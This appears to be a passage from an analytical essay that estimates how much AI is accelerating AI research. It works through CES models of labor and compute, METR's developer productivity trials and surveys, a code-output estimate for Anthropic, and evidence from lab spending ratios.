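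Davidson said that on this view the alien company would have no use for more chips, because its staff couldn't write code fast enough to use the ones they had. Davidson finds this implausible, since the aliens could search automatically through model designs or run all their experiments at large scale. But a low ρ doesn't have to mean that more chips would be useless. At ρ = −0.4, running ten times as many large experiments would still give a 1.6x speedup to a lab with a tenth of today's labor, compared with 2.4x for today's lab, and that difference seems believable.

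A lab with abundant labor might also avoid the shortage by building smaller models. Greenblatt estimates that AutomatedCorp could aim for a training run about a thousand times smaller, which would set it back a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Very fast research could make up for that. Davidson agrees this is plausible, but doubts that labs could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2.

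Another possibility is that experiments have a minimum length. If researchers spend half their time waiting for results, a lab would be 5.5x slower with staff who work ten times slower, but only 1.8x faster with staff who work ten times faster. The slowdown is plausible, because experiments would finish long before anyone was ready for the next step. However, people partly choose how long experiments take. They start overnight runs because they sleep at night, and faster staff would choose shorter runs where they could. The largest training runs, which take months, would be harder to shorten.

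Davidson sketched a formula for this in which progress rises almost in proportion to research effort up to some threshold, then only with its logarithm. In a simplified version,

progress = ln(1 + √(labor × experiments) / threshold)

If today's labs are exactly at the threshold, a million times the labor would speed up progress 10x. If the threshold is a hundred times higher, the speedup would be about 240x. A lab with a tenth of the labor would be 2.5x slower in the first case and 3.2x slower in the second, so even a good estimate of the slowdown would tell us little about where the threshold is. Davidson doesn't believe there is a threshold near today's level. More research has never become pointless in other sciences, and the threshold would have to be chosen specifically to make the gains end just above today's labs.

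Finally, labor may stop helping beyond some point however much compute there is, which Greenblatt suggested as a way to defend low ceilings. More compute would always speed up progress, but labor would multiply the pace only up to a cap. A slow lab would be well below the cap and would benefit from extra chips as much as any other lab. A lab that kept expanding its staff and chips together would eventually gain nothing from more staff, an implication Greenblatt considers somewhat crazy. Davidson finds it less strange, because researchers may learn nothing about huge models from tiny experiments and there may be a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment. But Davidson doubts that such a cap would matter before progress was ten times faster. The slow lab is no evidence against a distant cap, but high pay for researchers suggests that today's labs haven't reached one.

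### Asking in both directions

Asking about less labor as well as more would give forecasters a second answer from each person. Every row below has the same 2.4x speedup for tenfold labor, but a different slowdown for a tenth of the labor.

| ρ | α | Slowdown with a tenth of the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.34 | 6.9x | 2.9x |
| −0.4 | 0.50 | 4.1x | 5.7x |
| −0.27 | 0.54 | 3.4x | 10x |
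| 0 | 0.61 | 2.4x | none |

A researcher who answered 2.4x for more labor and 7x for less would have to expect a ceiling of about 3x. If that seemed too low, they would have to change one of the two answers.

The Slack poll of six safety researchers implies both answers. By the film argument, their median of 1.18x with more compute means that staff ten times slower would make progress 8.5x slower, and their median of 0.6x with less compute means that staff ten times faster would make it 6x faster. A CES function through both points has a ρ of about −0.6, lower than the manufacturing estimate, but an α of only 0.12, so its ceiling is nearly 40x. Six people are far too few for a forecast, but their answers show that inputs can be poor substitutes and still allow a large speedup if today's labs depend mostly on labor.

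People still have to answer the reversed question by intuition, because nobody has worked at a lab where everyone thinks ten times slower. The claim that such a lab would be 10x slower is Greenblatt's guess, not a survey result. Respondents who hear "ten times" in both questions may anchor on it both times, or choose their second answer to match the first. A survey could ask half of them about the slow lab first, and specify whether that lab has had years to adapt. It could also ask whether the slow lab would want more chips, since the explanations for a low ceiling imply different answers.

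## How well do researchers judge speedups that have already happened?

AI agents already write most of the code at some leading labs, so researchers now have some experience of abundant labor. Their estimates of the speedup so far are easier to check than their estimates for 30 or 900 times the labor. If they misjudge a speedup that has already happened, their guesses about a much larger one deserve less trust.

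### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 software developers. Each had contributed to a large open-source project, for five years on average. They listed real tasks from that project and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

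The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, which would mean they had worked 1.25 times as fast. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so they had worked 0.84 times as fast. Outside experts were even further off. A group of 54 machine learning experts from leading labs and universities forecast a 38% cut, and 34 economics experts forecast 39%.

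The developers could usually tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, and researchers have to make the same kind of comparison when they answer questions about speedups.

Screen recordings suggest how the developers could have missed the slowdown. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They may have noticed the typing they saved more easily than the time they lost. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from the slowdown itself. They note that these developers knew their large, old projects unusually well, and that better AI could reverse the result.

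AI probably does speed developers up now. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were often missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

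Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. A lab measuring its own speedup this way would face the same problems, which get worse as the tools improve.

### Asking about value instead of speed

METR then turned to the survey in which people reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value. It covered 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. In METR's example of how far speed and value can diverge, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI. That alone makes the whole week look 3.9 times as productive (0.9 + 30 × 0.1), even if the website has little value.

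Two of METR's three questions about value correspond to faster people and more people. In one, METR asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In the other, it asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire instead. Because of the parallel penalty, the number of copies should be larger than the speedup implied by the first answer, but METR didn't clearly find this. People may not think about the penalty unless someone brings it up. If so, Forethought's interviewees may also have treated thirty copies as nearly equivalent to one person working thirty times as fast.

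Several facts suggest the answers are too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

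Respondents also estimated the gain in value at other dates, with medians of 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure matches what the developers in the first trial expected at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey respondents did different work, so they may have been right about their own gains, but their agreement with the developers' forecast is not evidence that they were.

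### From one person's gain to a company's

In late 2024, the AI 2027 forecasters asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress across their whole company. They answered about 1.1x to 1.2x. A later list has five answers, including one from a former lab researcher. These range from just over 1.05x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x.

These numbers are consistent with the METR survey. With Greenblatt's elasticity of 0.55 for labor, the 1.3x gain that METR's respondents reported for March 2025 would speed up research by 1.16x. But both figures are self-reports and could share the same bias.

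In 2025, a critic told the forecasters that the true speedup was probably closer to 2x. The critic cited a researcher who claimed to get two to ten times as much done with AI, and the head of an 80-person engineering company who had said that engineering was no longer a bottleneck. The forecasters replied that these were gains in labor, while progress also depends on compute and data. They expected researchers outside the leading labs to report larger gains, because their work usually needs less compute.

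The critic also asked why the AI 2027 website gave a speedup of only 1.05x for December 2024 when the survey median was 1.2x. Cutting a 20% gain to 5% removes three quarters of it, and the critic would have expected a cut of at most half. The forecasters preferred to compare exponents. Since 1.2 to the power 0.27 is about 1.05, the cut corresponds to an elasticity of 0.27. The choice of elasticity makes little difference for small gains, but a fourfold gain in labor would speed up progress by 1.5x at an elasticity of 0.27 and by 2.1x at 0.55.

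However, the survey had asked about progress, so anyone who understood the question had already made this adjustment. The forecasters believed that some respondents had not, and that people tend to adjust too little. They also said they had made their own estimate mostly independently, and that the survey and the website compared today's AI with models from different years. The 0.27 is therefore not a measured elasticity. The forecasters said they would correct the answers less if respondents explained how they got from labor to progress.

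### Eight times the code

Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. Kwa's estimate of researchers' productivity gain, which METR published in July, starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code.

In the simplest version, a researcher's output is the square root of code times the square root of everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

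This version sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, σ, at 1. Other values hardly change the result, because researchers would also divide their time differently. The table shows the results if they always divide it as productively as possible.

| σ | Code | Other work | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8x | 1.66x | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 1x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 8x | 0.34x | 2.91x |

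When σ is 0.5, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding and get 1.66 times as much other work done, which makes up for most of the loss. When σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding. But they do only a third as much other work, which cancels most of the gain.

The two effects would cancel less completely if the increase were much larger. If code output had grown 64-fold, total output would have risen 3.8x with σ at 0.5 and 17x with σ at 2. Kwa's method will therefore become less precise if code output keeps growing.

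The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more than σ. If that share is 30% instead of half, the simple formula gives 1.9x, and if it is 70%, the formula gives 4.3x. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, so this estimate also depends on an informal poll.

The other weak point is that developers may write more lines for the same task when they can use AI, as they did in METR's first trial. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain in productivity falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suspected that AI code was 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it had very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5-fold, and its square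 root is 1.6x.

Evidence from outside the labs supports the doubts about code. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but software releases by far less. But AI now helps with more than code. If it made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83x would rise to 3.2x. Kwa settled on about 2.5x for the gain from coding agents alone.

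All of these figures measure labor. A more productive researcher still has to wait for experiments, so progress speeds up by less than the researcher's output does. The eightfold increase in code isn't enough to estimate how much less, because the calculation leaves out compute.

### The newest figures from the labs

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress directly. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The doubling of progress that Cotra described comes from this assessment and applies to well-defined tasks. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the doubling, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current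 acceleration to AI.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4x when models from other labs are included. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also included some help from AI.

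If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's even split between software and training compute, software progress would be 2.6 times as fast. The table shows the elasticity this implies for three estimates of the gain in labor.

| Estimated gain in labor at Anthropic | Elasticity for overall progress | Elasticity for software progress |
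|---|---|---|
| 2.8x (Kwa, from code in spring 2026) | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 4x (median of 130 staff, March 2026) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 12x (informal staff estimate, autumn 2026) | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The 2.8x is probably too low for this purpose. It would mean that experiment compute hardly matters for software, and it leaves out help with other work and any improvement since spring. The 12x is probably too high, because METR measured progress over a whole year and staff had less capable AI for most of it. The people who gave that estimate may also have exaggerated. A small effect on progress could mean that compute is a severe bottleneck or that people overrate their own gains, and we can't tell which from these data.

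The 4x figure comes from a poll of Anthropic staff about Claude Mythos Preview. To try to exclude low-value extra work, Anthropic asked them how much their output had increased on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing.

Even so, the middle row gives weak support to the 2025 forecast based on the compute polls. That forecast used an elasticity of 0.60 for the effect of faster researchers on software progress, but the acceleration range of 1.1x to 2.9x is consistent with almost any elasticity. The row also covers only a severalfold gain in labor, and the elasticity could be much lower by the time labor has grown 900-fold.

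Anthropic's judgment has changed quickly. In April 2026 the company said the acceleration from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Cotra reports that by November it was telling prospective investors it might imminently reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already reached that threshold.

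OpenAI's figures mostly measure activity. Its agents work a total of 24.8 hours, or 3.1 workdays, for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't make researchers 3.1 times as productive, since many agents can run at once and some of their work may be worth little. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August. This measure is closer to research output, but extra chips could have caused some of the increase.

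### Do labs spend as if extra researchers were worth more than chips?

Companies' spending is another check on what researchers say. A company that thinks an extra million dollars would achieve more if spent on salaries than on chips should hire people until that is no longer true. If output follows a power law in staff and chips, a company that spends efficiently will divide its budget between them in proportion to their elasticities.

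A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's analysis guessed that Anthropic would progress 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers, but only 1.18 times as fast with twice the chips. These guesses correspond to elasticities of 0.58 and 0.24, which imply that Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter estimated that it spent 0.28 times as much on researchers as on research compute. If a lab with the same ratio had a $28 million payroll and $100 million of compute, another million dollars could buy 3.6% more researchers, which would speed up progress by 2.1%, or 1% more chips, which would speed it up by 0.24%. The lab would therefore be wasting a great deal of money.

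The commenter thought it more likely that the assumptions were flawed. New staff need training and managers, which may cost a fast-growing lab more than their wages. Some compute comes through partnerships such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, so labs may not pay the market price for it. Labs may also buy chips to serve customers, or stockpile them for a time when AI can do the research.

One of the paper's authors agreed that hiring costs and bulk discounts could distort the comparison, but offered a different spending figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That ratio of 0.7 reduces the mismatch from ninefold to about 3.6-fold. If the $700 million excludes shares, and salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume elsewhere, the ratio is 1.75 and the mismatch almost disappears.

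The AI Futures Model fits the lower spending figures better. With a ceiling of 20x, its elasticities are about 0.18 for more coders and 0.40 for compute, so a lab that believed them would spend 0.44 times as much on coders as on compute. Plausible ratios of coder spending to compute spending range from 0.28 to 1.75, so this check can't determine which set of elasticities is right.

Whitfill and Wu also use spending, but to estimate how easily labor and compute replace each other. Their two models give opposite answers because, relative to wages, raw compute became much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive. Staff made up a shrinking share of the labs' costs over that period, as if labs were replacing people with the cheaper chips. But if large experiments are what matters, labs kept paying for them because people couldn't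 replace them. The σ of 2.58 for raw compute is not robust. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, where the inputs are slight complements, when compute prices are calculated differently. The estimate for large experiments stays near or below zero in the same checks, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Both models also assume that labs buy the cheapest effective mix of people and chips, so if the mismatch in spending is real, neither estimate is reliable.
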